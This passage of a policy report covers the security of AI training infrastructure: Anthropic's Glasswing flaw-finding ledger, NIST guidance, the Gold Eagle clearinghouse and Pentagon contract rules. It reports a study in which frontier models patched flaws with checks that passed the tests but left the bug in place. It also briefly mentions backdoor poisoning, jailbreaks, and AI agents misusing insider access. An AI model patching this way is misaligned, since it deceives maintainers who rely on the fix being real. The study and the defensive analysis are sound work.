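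Nguyen and colleagues link these problems to the opacity of models and data. A developer can make file loading safer by changing code and then test the change. But a model's malicious output does not come from any single weight, and deleting a private document from a dataset does not remove it from a model that has already learned from it. Retraining may cost millions of dollars, and someone who downloaded the model may not have the data to do it. Often the best available fix is indirect, such as filtering the model's output, which leaves the fault in the weights.

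Public discussions can also provide early warning. When attackers put a hidden cryptocurrency miner in the Ultralytics package, which runs YOLO image models, users noticed that the version on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub. In a thread with more than 150 interactions, they worked out what had happened. By contrast, disclosure through an official vulnerability database can take up to 392 days, according to research that Nguyen and colleagues cite.

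### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to use AI to find flaws in important software. The project's partners search their own products with Anthropic's Mythos model, and Anthropic searches open-source projects. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

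Anthropic keeps a public ledger of its open-source findings. It first publishes a hash of each finding's details and reveals the project's name only when the disclosure period ends, so anyone can then check that the details have not changed. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
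| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly by Anthropic | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, the vulnerability data company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. By that count, 4.3% of the reported flaws were fixed, or 0.6% of all 37,966 findings. Anthropic's own higher figure of 629 patches gives 12.4% of reported flaws.

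Anthropic's count is larger because it includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German technology site. This is the better measure of progress, although a patch protects users only once they install it. Between VulnCheck's September and November reviews, the number marked as fixed rose by only 15, while Anthropic's count of patches rose from 421 to 629.

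Anthropic blames the backlog on the time people need to check its findings. In the six months to 8 October, its models found more than 29,000 possible flaws, and reviewers checked about 6,000. At that rate, checking the 31,590 findings still unreviewed in November would take more than two and a half years, even if the models found nothing new. Anthropic also acknowledges that it has not yet reported many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity.

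To speed things up, Anthropic now offers unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the option as intended for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This approach shifts the checking to maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 that curl had published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low-severity vulnerabilities and nine were still awaiting a decision, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

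Those results are far worse than the 94.2% of reviewed findings that the security firms confirmed. The firms used a looser definition, which includes real bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. One project is also a small sample, and an unusual one if earlier searches had already removed its easier bugs. But maintainers decide what gets fixed, so their judgement is a better guide to how much work the reports create.

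Maintainers also tend to rate the flaws as less serious than Claude does. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), VulnCheck's September review, compared findings that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. With so many findings rated high or critical, Claude's ratings hardly help anyone decide which to address first.

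VulnCheck's criticism based on duplicates is weaker. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a match with another of the company's own findings, but VulnCheck takes the 1,654 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. The 18 flaws that maintainers patched before Anthropic reported them are better evidence of harmful delay.

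Commercial partners appear to fix flaws faster, because they own the code and can pay people to work on it. In its first results, Anthropic reported that a Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual. The open-source ledger does not include these fixes, so it understates what the project has achieved.

AI could also write the patches, but it has been less reliable at that. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six complex, high-impact flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Few patches met that standard. The models often blocked only some of those ways, or added a check that passed the tests but left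 the underlying mistake in place. The researchers chose hard cases, so the success rate for simple bugs is probably higher. A maintainer still has to review each patch, which takes much of the time that AI was supposed to save.

### AI-found flaws beneath the training software

None of the flaws that Anthropic had published by 2 November was in PyTorch, Ray, Nvidia's software or vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. Claude may have found flaws there, because the ledger does not show the names of projects whose disclosure period is still open.

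Several published flaws affect software that training clusters depend on. A flaw in runc, a program that starts containers, allowed a malicious container image to write to the host's files. Another in Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, could let a customer's virtual machine tamper with the host's memory. Two flaws in the Linux kernel could give an ordinary user administrator rights. An attacker on a shared training host could use flaws like these to get past the barriers between customers, so a training team should also search for flaws in packages that don't have "AI" in the description.

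### Choosing what to fix first

The French technology site Clubic reported in November 2026 that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year, more than twice the total for 2025, and that attackers exploit about 1.4% of them. That averages more than 300 new flaws a day, of which attackers exploit between four and five. Choosing which flaws to deal with first is called triage.

If a training team's component lists matched 2% of the year's entries, the team would have 2,000 flaws to assess. At an hour each, that would take one person about a year. At the average rate of exploitation, attackers would be using only 28 of those flaws.

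Stopping a run on 1,024 GPUs for an hour costs about $2,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Stopping separately for each of the 2,000 flaws would cost about $4.1 million, compared with about $57,000 for the 28. The team could fix the others during one planned hour a month, for about $25,000 a year.

To find the urgent flaws, the team can first compare its list with CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. It should then look for flaws that a stranger or another customer could reach, especially on machines that hold model weights or credentials. A flaw's urgency can depend on which machine it affects, as these examples show.

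| Flaw | Situation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ray's missing login (CVE-2023-48022) | Attackers exploit it, and the whole office can reach the dashboard | Restrict the network and turn on tokens today |
| MLflow's redirect flaw (CVE-2026-64849) | Attacks began within hours of its getting a CVE number | Install version 3.15.0 today |
| Nvidia's container flaw (CVE-2025-23266) | Other customers run containers on the same host | Switch off the vulnerable helper today, then upgrade |
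| The same Nvidia flaw | Only the team's own images run on a dedicated machine | Upgrade at the next planned stop |
| Keras's fixed seed | The team does not use privacy noise | Choose a random seed for the next run |

Evidence of exploitation comes too late to protect the first victims. A team that waited for CISA to list Ray's CVE-2025-62593 would have stayed exposed for months after the fix came out. The 1.4% average is also a poor guide to the risk from a state agency that wants one lab's weights, because such an attacker may use a flaw only once and hide the attack. A lab with valuable weights should therefore fix reachable flaws on the machines that hold them even if nobody has reported an attack.

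VulnCheck argues that Glasswing's findings are less dangerous than Anthropic suggested. By 9 November, it had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them, compared with about six at the average rate. But Glasswing aims to find flaws before attackers do, so the low figure could also mean that the project is working.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The US government has set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing flaws. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026 in *Executive Order 14409* (2026), and the White House launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The law firm Steptoe lists the clearinghouse's members as the Treasury, defence and homeland security secretaries, the National Cyber Director, and the heads of the NSA and CISA.

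Under the order, the clearinghouse's main jobs are to coordinate scanning so that organisations do not repeat each other's work, confirm that reported flaws are real, and help decide which patches to produce and distribute first. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. According to Inside Privacy, a legal blog, the White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun receiving and ranking flaws from several industries.

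The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places the programme in the Treasury Department. But SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not named the agency that would run it from day to day, or explained how it would work with CISA's existing programmes. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reported that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

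Glasswing's record suggests that a clearinghouse could help when several AI companies scan the same library. It could merge their reports before they reach the library's maintainers, and use a common ranking in place of severity labels that mark nearly everything as urgent. It could not have prevented the duplicates in Anthropic's ledger, which came from the company's own scans. Gold Eagle also coordinates repairs but does not direct companies to make them, so a maintainer with 45 reports would still need time to deal with them.

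A central collection of unfixed flaws would also be valuable to attackers, who could steal it and use it to choose targets before any patch exists. When Gold Eagle began, the administration had not specified how it would protect this information.

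## Voluntary guidance: NIST's drafts and the bills in Congress

NIST, the US standards institute, writes security advice that AI developers may ignore without legal penalty. Its draft SP 800-239 of July 2026 deals most directly with the machines that train models, and divides an AI data centre into four zones. Some bills in Congress would order the government to write more voluntary guidance.

### The threats and recommendations in SP 800-239

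The draft responds to the White House's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. Guo and Tomlinson started from NIST's existing threat analysis and security controls for scientific supercomputers. They worked out how an AI data centre differs from a scientific supercomputer, listed the threats to the data centre and suggested measures against them.

*A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the draft as implementing the plan's call. Guo and Tomlinson describe it more modestly, calling their recommendations basic and their list of measures incomplete. They intend the draft to prepare for later guidelines, and acknowledge in their conclusion that there are still no settled standards or accepted good practice for securing AI data centres in particular.

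The Foundation for American Innovation examined the same gap by surveying widely used general standards, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, to find where their assumptions about data centre design don't hold for AI. Developers therefore have plenty of security standards, but they have to work out for themselves how to apply them to a training cluster. OWASP, a software security non-profit, is also trying to help with a list of the top ten risks for AI data centres and neoclouds, which are companies that rent out GPUs.

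Guo and Tomlinson group the threats under 14 headings. Many are attacks that have already happened or that researchers have demonstrated, such as poisoned datasets, the fake torchtriton package, container escapes, malicious firmware and flipped bits in GPU memory. They also describe some less familiar problems:

- **Training at several sites.** A single site may not have enough power and cooling for the largest models, so companies link data centres over long distances. Microsoft uses dedicated fibre-optic cables for this. An attacker could intercept or alter the traffic between sites.
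- **AI agents as insiders.** An agent that works inside the data centre has access much like an employee's, and could misuse it or expose data by mistake.
- **Mutual distrust on shared machines.** Users want to keep their data private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator has to guard against malicious code from its own customers.
- **Records for auditors.** Operators need to follow data from its collection to its eventual influence on the weights. This is a distant goal, since even the Apertus team could not trace its models' mistake about their maker.

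The draft is unpolished in places. It reports that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation has fallen by "more than 1,000" since 2018, but gives no unit.

The draft groups its recommendations under six headings. For each heading, the table lists an action an engineer could take and a decision the draft leaves to the reader.

| Recommendation | What an engineer could do | What the draft leaves open |
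|---|---|---|
| Protect the access zone | Log customers' queries with the model's answers, and screen prompts | Which patterns of queries are suspicious |
| Monitor and log activity | Record who opens or changes each dataset and model | Which events should raise an alarm |
| Combine zero trust with hardware protection | Require a login for every internal service, and turn on verified start-up | Which services to change first |
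| Keep people in control of critical actions | Require approval before a model goes into production | Whether copying the weights also needs approval |
| Make training tolerate faults | After a failure, recompute only the lost part of a step | How to tell sabotage from an ordinary failure |
| Design in security and verification | Plan tests and monitoring before building | Which tests a data centre should pass |

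### What an engineer could change after reading it

Zero trust is the most useful idea in the draft for somebody who runs a training cluster. It requires every user, device and program to prove its identity with each request, even from inside the network. An engineer who applied this to Ray would turn on its token login even on a private network, which Anyscale long considered unnecessary. But the draft discusses the schedulers SLURM and Kubernetes and does not mention Ray, so the engineer would already need to know that Ray's dashboard accepts jobs.

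The advice on fault tolerance is also fairly concrete. If one machine fails partway through a training step, the others can repeat only the lost work, so the job does not have to go back to its last checkpoint. This reduces the time lost to crashes, including deliberate ones. It could also help a saboteur, because a team is less likely to investigate a crash that delayed it by only a few seconds.

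For several of the threats it lists, the draft gives engineers little to act on, although the measures it omits are well known and would fit on one page. Guo and Tomlinson describe the torchtriton attack but do not recommend pinning packages by hash, waiting before installing new versions or separating build machines. They note that incidents involving malicious models on sites such as Hugging Face have increased, but do not recommend safetensors or signed models. They cite research on flipping bits in GPU memory but do not advise operators to turn on error-correcting memory.

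Two of the draft's claims are too strong. The first is that zero trust "prevents" an attacker who has compromised one component from stealing a model. Hawkins's team at IBM used valid credentials to take clients' models, and a zero-trust system might also have accepted those credentials. Such a system can limit what each account reaches and require a second login factor, which makes theft harder but still possible.

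The second is that confidential computing keeps data safe from the data centre's own operators. The TEE.fail attack of 2025 showed that someone who can open a server, as an operator's staff can, may be able to defeat that protection. Guo and Tomlinson do not mention this attack, although a reader choosing a cloud provider needs to know about it.

The draft is more useful at the planning stage. A company about to build a data centre or rent part of one can go through the four zones and ask what separates them. For example, it can ask whether the provider clears GPU memory between customers and who can access the management chips on the servers. An engineer with only a few hours to work on an existing cluster would get more from its software's documentation.

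### Who has to follow it

Organisations outside government may use the draft "on a voluntary basis", according to its legal notice. NIST writes such documents under a law on the security of federal information systems. Even within government, NIST's guidelines do not apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems agree. The law does not cover a private company's training cluster unless another rule or contract brings it into scope.

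The public comment period closed on 25 September 2026. NIST's page for Guo and Tomlinson's draft shows only the July version, and by early December NIST did not appear to have released a final version or the comments. Ten weeks is not long for a technical standard, so the delay is little evidence that the work has stalled. All the comments are subject to release under the US Freedom of Information Act, so an outsider could request them.

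### Three other guides to securing a training environment

A team setting up a cluster to fine-tune a model has to decide who can log in, which data and software to accept, where to keep the weights and what to record. Besides SP 800-239, it could consult NIST's guide to secure AI development, NIST's unfinished cybersecurity profile for AI, or RAND's lifecycle guide.

**SP 800-218A** is the NIST document closest to this report's subject. It adapts NIST's general advice on writing secure software to generative AI development. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes it as identifying the security-critical parts of a model and good practices for protecting them. The guide advises developers to check training data for signs of poisoning and tampering, and to record where the data came from when they know. It also advises them to keep weights separate from training data and to give each account only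 the access it needs to pipelines and model registries.

A developer could turn the guide into a list of tasks, but some of them would still be hard. Its advice to look for poisoned data does not help much, because 250 documents can plant a backdoor and no known filter catches them all. Its advice on access control is easier to follow, because an administrator can list the accounts that can open a registry and revoke access for those that do not need it.

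**The Cyber AI Profile** has a wider audience. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) arrange their advice under the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For each function, the profile covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. Its section on securing AI concentrates on problems that arise when an organisation adds AI to its existing systems, so it is aimed more at a bank that buys a chatbot than at a laboratory that trains one.

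The profile is meant to be technology-neutral, so that it applies to any product and does not go out of date when one changes, but readers have to translate each desired outcome into settings for particular software. A company that already organises its security around the Cybersecurity Framework can at least add AI to a framework it knows.

NIST's planned **control overlays** are supposed to add more detail. They start from SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls that many organisations already use. An overlay selects the controls that suit one kind of system, changes or explains them where necessary, and fills in values that the catalogue leaves blank. For instance, the catalogue's dual authorization control requires two people to approve an action, but each organisation decides which actions to include. An overlay for AI developers could require this approval for copying a checkpoint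 or changing a training run's code.

That would be much more useful than general advice to protect the weights. But the overlay for AI developers, which would connect the controls in SP 800-53 to the practices in SP 800-218A, is still only a proposal. The other four proposed overlays cover generative AI, predictive AI, single agents and groups of agents. In January, NIST (2026) outlined the predictive AI overlay and asked readers how technical and detailed the overlays should be. Predictive AI includes programs that screen job applications or assess loans, so this outline is of limited use to a team that trains language models.

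**RAND's lifecycle guide** comes from outside government and has no official force. It recommends isolation, narrow access and monitoring of the training loss. In a day, an engineer could set up an alarm for sudden jumps in the loss, which would catch crude sabotage but not a carefully designed backdoor.

| Guide | Main reader | Advice for the fine-tuning team | What the team still has to decide |
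|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-218A | AI developers | Check data, separate weights from data, limit access to pipelines and registries | How to detect poison; which accounts need access |
| Cyber AI Profile | Organisations that use AI or face AI-enabled attacks | Organise security under six functions | Which settings achieve each outcome |
| Planned developer overlay | AI developers | None published yet | Everything |
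| RAND's lifecycle guide | AI developers | Isolate training, limit access, watch the loss | How large a jump in the loss should raise an alarm |

SP 800-218A, SP 800-239 and RAND's guide agree on their main advice to developers, which is to keep access narrow and monitor training closely. A team that did both would have made several of the attacks in earlier sections harder. The guides are least specific about measures that slow researchers down. For example, a developer that agrees access should be narrow still has to decide whether an engineer may restart a crashed run at midnight without waking a colleague.

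### NIST's timetable

NIST finished SP 800-218A quickly. It accepted comments on the draft until 2 June 2024 and published the final version in July (NIST, 2024). The later documents have taken longer.

| Document | Progress | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-218A | Final version in July 2024 | Nothing |
| Cyber AI Profile | Concept paper in February 2025, preliminary draft in December 2025 | Full public draft, then final version |
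| Control overlays | Concept paper in August 2025, outline of one overlay in January 2026 | Full drafts, then final versions |
| SP 800-239 | First public draft in July 2026 | Final version; detailed guidelines based on it |

In May 2026 Victoria Pillitteri, a manager at NIST, expected the profile and a draft overlay for predictive AI to appear that summer. An overlay for agents would follow in late summer or early autumn, and NIST planned to finish the guidance by 2027, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines*. Pillitteri wanted to publish the drafts one after another so that NIST could learn from each, but she accepted that standards could not keep pace with AI.

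NIST seems to have missed the first of those dates. Comments on the preliminary draft of the profile closed on 30 January, but the project's web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the profile's status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST updated the overlays' web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on 20 October, but it still had nothing newer than the January outline.

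The purpose of that update was to change the name. An executive order of 29 September 2026 required federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so the Cyber AI Profile became the Cyber SI Profile and the overlays changed from COSAiS to COSIS. Older documents keep their titles. The advice is unchanged, but developers searching for it now have to try both names.

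### H.R. 9363 and the NSA playbook

Congress can tell an agency to write guidance without making anybody follow it. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated 22 June, is an example. It would replace the text of the AI Security and Innovation Act and set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. NIST already has a centre with a similar job, which helped to produce SP 800-239. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, titled with that centre's current name, describes its work with industry in terms of voluntary standards and agreements. The bill would give such a centre a basis in law.

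The centre would evaluate and improve security measures against threats that include these seven:

- model serialization attacks, such as pickle files that run code when opened
- model tampering
- data leakage
- prompt injection
- model extraction, or copying a model by querying it
- jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules
- supply-chain attacks

Three of the seven (prompt injection, extraction and jailbreaks) mainly concern finished models. The list does not name insiders, and it covers data poisoning only if poisoning counts as tampering. The centre could still work on both, because the list is not meant to be complete. Elsewhere, the bill mentions standards for data centres and for security mechanisms built into hardware.

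Companies could also agree to let the centre evaluate their AI systems for risks to national or economic security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. These evaluations would cover what a model can do, but not whether an intern can read its weights or whether the developer has patched its container software.

An unusual clause would have the centre find out whether developers are adopting its standards and what prevents them. This would be valuable, because guidance that nobody follows may need rewriting or replacing with a rule. However, the bill does not require the centre to publish its findings. The annual report to Congress need not cover adoption, and the clause that lets the director publish certain evaluations does not extend to it. The director could send the findings to the National Security Council and the White House science office.

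The centre could not make or enforce rules. Information from a company would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the centre could publish it only with the company's consent. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use the information to regulate the company's related activities. A laboratory could therefore admit to a weakness without giving a regulator evidence, but a state with its own security rules would have to find that evidence another way.

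The bill would authorise $20 million a year, and the section creating the centre would expire after five years. Renting 1,024 GPUs for a year at $2 per GPU-hour would cost about $18 million, so the centre would have little money for large technical evaluations on top of its other work. It could pay up to 15 technical experts more than normal government rates.

Bills for an NSA security playbook also rely on advice. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, introduced in the House in June 2025, would direct the agency's AI security centre to write a playbook on protecting advanced AI from theft. The NSA could draw on secret intelligence about how foreign states attack companies, which NIST cannot print in a public draft. But the NSA can already publish advice without a new law, so a playbook law would mainly make it give this subject priority. The agency helped write the 2025 guidance on training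 data, and in October 2026 the NSA (2026) joined NIST's AI centre, CISA and others in issuing practices for handling AI incidents.

S. 5061, a Senate bill, would instead impose duties and fines. Under H.R. 9363, a developer that ignored the centre's advice would risk at most an unfavourable assessment, which might never become public. The threat of a fine gives a company a reason to comply only if it expects someone to notice a violation.

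### The case for voluntary guidance

Supporters of voluntary guidance can point to speed, candour and flexibility, although NIST's recent record is weak evidence of speed. The Cyber AI Profile is still unfinished nearly two years after its concept paper, and attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in that time. A binding rule might have taken even longer, since officials would also have had to settle its scope and penalties, but that is little help to a developer that needs guidance now.

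One advantage of voluntary advice is that developers can drop it if it turns out to be wrong. Once Souly and colleagues had cast doubt on the US agencies' advice to dilute poisoned data with clean data, developers could stop following it immediately. If the law had required dilution, they might have had to keep spending money on it until the law changed.

One argument for voluntary guidance is that companies will describe their problems more openly to an adviser than to a regulator. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises what companies and researchers told NIST about the security of AI agents. Anthropic and Microsoft argued that the government's existing definitions of a security incident do not fit an agent that has permission to use a system and then causes harm. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network called for a catalogue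 of AI vulnerabilities like the CVE list.

These comments are useful, but companies also comment on proposed regulations. Candour about a company's own failures matters more, and public filings are unlikely to contain it. The confidentiality clause in H.R. 9363 might encourage companies to share such information privately, but outsiders would then find it hard to judge whether the centre had used it.

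Flexibility is the best of the three arguments. A rule that every image must match its recorded hash would make developers discard a lot of harmless data, and a team of four could hardly manage two-person approval for every restart. Guidance lets each developer choose the measures that suit its machines and staff.

### The case against it

The same freedom lets a developer skip whatever is inconvenient. When Anthropic adopted its stricter security standard in 2025, it was free to exclude employees with lasting access to the systems that process its weights. To its credit, Anthropic publicly disclosed the exception, but a developer that made the same exception without disclosing it might never have to explain it.

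There is little evidence on how many AI developers follow NIST's advice. The Technology Policy Institute lists SP 800-218A among the frameworks that the filings cited, which shows that people in the field know about it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Cybersecurity Coalition, Hacking Policy Council Comment on NIST Cyber AI Profile* calls the general Cybersecurity Framework "widely adopted", but it is a statement of support from two industry-facing groups and gives no figures. Neither source shows whether companies that cite a framework have changed anything on their clusters. H.R. 9363 would ask the centre for figures on adoption, which suggests that good ones don't yet exist.

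The earlier cases better show what happens when people are free to ignore security advice. Some maintainers of image datasets began publishing hashes after Carlini and colleagues warned them, but newer datasets still came out without them. Most operators of exposed LiteLLM gateways had replaced the example key, but an attacker could still use it on the rest.

Ray is a worse case. Its security guide told users to isolate their clusters, but the number of exposed servers grew even after the first attacks became public. Anyscale could protect more users by changing the default setting than by advising them, because a default also protects people who never read the guide. NIST might therefore achieve more by persuading the maintainers of a few popular programs to change their defaults than by writing to everyone who runs them.

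LiteLLM's staff had already listed their leaked key for cancellation, but it still worked, so they did not need more guidance on cancelling keys. An outside inspector might have caught the failure by comparing the list with the keys that still worked, though a yearly inspection could easily have come too early or too late.

The other reason to doubt that advice is enough is that a laboratory must spend its own money and research time on security, while other people may suffer if someone steals a dangerous model and misuses it. The laboratory also has to worry that competitors will not take the same precautions. Under a binding standard, they would all have to spend the money and time, at least within one country.

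Congress could not simply make SP 800-239 compulsory, because the drafts leave open details that inspectors would need to enforce it fairly. An inspector can check whether a cluster rejects jobs from people without a login, or whether two people approved each copy of a checkpoint, but two competent inspectors could disagree about whether a company had adopted zero trust. NIST plans to put many of the missing details in its unfinished developer overlay.

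## Requirements through contracts: the Pentagon's AI security framework

A government that does not regulate AI developers can still refuse to buy from those with poor security. In December 2025 Congress ordered the US Department of Defense, which the administration also calls the Department of War, to turn security advice for AI into requirements for its contractors. The order is Section 1513 of the annual defence policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026. Nearly a year later the department did not appear to have published the requirements, and it had suspended part of the certification programme they were supposed to build on.

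### What Section 1513 covers

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) defines the covered technology broadly to include any AI system the Pentagon acquires, along with its source code, weights, algorithms, development data and evaluation software. This covers most of what an attacker on a training pipeline would want to steal or alter. The definition does not name the machines that train the model, but the framework must include physical security, and protecting the weights requires securing the cluster that holds them.

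The rules cover any company that has an agreement with the department to develop, deploy, store or host such a system. A lab that sells nothing to the Pentagon is therefore outside them. In May 2026 the department announced AI agreements with eight technology companies, but left out Anthropic, with which it was in dispute over military uses of Claude. The eventual rules would bind a lab's suppliers, such as Mercor, only if they required the lab to pass on its obligations.

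It is less clear how far the rules could apply to the training of a commercial model, and the framework will have to settle this. A lab usually trains a model for all its customers and may sign a Pentagon contract only afterwards, to deploy or host the finished product. Under Section 1513, requirements should be "narrowly tailored" to what each contractor does, so the lab could argue that the rules don't cover its training cluster. The department could reply that the definition expressly includes the code and data used in development.

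The framework must address these risks, among others:

- insider threats and other risks involving the department's own workforce
- supply-chain risks, including counterfeit parts and data poisoning
- deliberate tampering with AI systems
- theft or accidental exposure of AI systems or data

The framework must also cover staff training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The insider clause mentions only the department's workforce. A lab intern's sabotage of a training run would count as tampering, and an engineer's copying of the weights would count as theft. However, the text does not require the department to set rules for how labs vet or supervise their employees.

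Security has to be proportionate to the harm that theft or tampering would cause. For the most capable models, the strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of national security systems, the computers the government uses for work such as intelligence and military command. This would be a big step up for a commercial lab. Anthropic's 2025 standard was aimed mainly at attackers without a state's resources.

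The department must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development against the benefit of reducing security risks. Congress gave no formula for this, and the two are hard to compare. A lab can calculate the cost of waiting overnight for a second engineer's approval, but nobody can say with much confidence how much the wait reduces the chance of theft.

In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) expect the department to lean towards speed. They point to a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and accepted the risks of "imperfect alignment". But alignment concerns how a model behaves, not whether a thief can copy it. Lawfare notes that Hegseth also included secure use in his definition of responsible AI, and considers cybersecurity one subject on which the Pentagon and Congress seem to agree. The memo is therefore fairly weak evidence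 that the department will neglect the security of model weights.

### Section 1512 and the department's own systems

Section 1512, which is easily confused with Section 1513, governs the department's own use of AI and places no direct duty on contractors. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), Congress gave the department 180 days to adopt a security policy for its AI systems. The policy must cover the same seven threats as H.R. 9363. By 31 August 2026, the department also had to review its existing practices and report any gaps to Congress, including the risks from AI software that its staff use without permission.

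Congress addressed counterfeit parts and data poisoning in Section 1513, but even the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) attributes them to Section 1512. The summary also describes Section 6601, which directs the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states. Much of the idea behind the NSA playbook bills is therefore already law, though the law only requires guidance.

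### How advice becomes an obligation

Section 1513 directs the department to draw on existing documents, including NIST's, as far as it can. If the framework recommended that two people approve every copy of a model's weights, that recommendation would have to go through several steps before it bound anyone.

| Step | What would happen to the recommendation | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
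| Framework | The department lists two-person approval as a best practice for the most capable models | No public version |
| Procurement rule | The department adds it to the DFARS, its supplement to the federal purchasing rules | No sign of a proposed rule |
| Contract clause | A lab accepts the duty by signing a contract | Depends on the rule |
| Assessment | The lab or an outside assessor checks that the approvals take place | Outside assessments suspended in July |

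Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's alert, treats the last of these steps as settled, describing Section 1513 as directing the department to build the framework into the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), its programme for checking contractors' security. But the section requires the department to extend existing programmes such as CMMC only "to the maximum extent feasible", and allows it to take "other similar action" instead of amending the DFARS. The department could, for instance, negotiate security terms contract by contract, which might be quicker but would give a lab more chance to negotiate them away.

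CMMC in its present form would do little to protect a training cluster. It checks whether contractors follow a NIST standard, SP 800-171, for protecting controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive government information that is not classified. A model trained on public web pages would not normally count as government information, however valuable its weights are. The AI framework would therefore have to cover more kinds of assets as well as add new security measures.

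Crowell & Moring think the Pentagon buys so much that its rules could become a standard for the wider market. This is plausible for model weights. If a lab sells the same model to the military and to other customers, protecting only the military copy achieves little, because a thief can steal the other one.

### What a contractor risks

Section 1513 contains no fines, but a contractor that cannot show the required level of security risks losing its contract or failing to win one. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, so the loss could be substantial. A lab with much larger commercial sales might still decide that a contract is not worth the extra security.

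A contractor risks more by lying about its security than by failing an assessment. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly uses a false statement to get paid by the government can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. An employee who knows of the fraud can bring the case on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. A court would still have to calculate the loss, which could be difficult if the government had received a working model.

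The same risk applies when a company assesses itself. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* warns that contractors' obligations and the risk of enforcement continue while outside assessments are suspended. An outside assessor might catch an honest mistake before the company signs anything, so a company relying on its own checks has good reason to do them carefully.

### What the department has delivered

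Congress set no deadline for the framework itself and required only a progress update by 16 June 2026. *Binders won't stop bullets*, a Washington Examiner opinion article published after that date, noted that the deadline had passed but did not say whether the department had met it. The update was to go to the congressional defence committees, which need not publish it, so the lack of a public copy does not show that the department failed to send one.

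No public version of the report due under Section 1512 appears to exist either, though Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* called attention to the report three weeks before its deadline. Contractors therefore have no requirements to prepare for beyond the general terms of the law, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the work the department has done.

### The record of CMMC

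CMMC is the best available evidence of how long the Pentagon takes to make a security standard binding. The department established the programme in 2019, and Congress wrote it into the NDAA for fiscal 2020. The department then revised it and completed the main rule only in October 2024, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*. Crowell & Moring date the end of the process to autumn 2025, six years after it began, and add that many contractors were still unprepared. If the AI framework took as long, it would reach contracts in about 2031.

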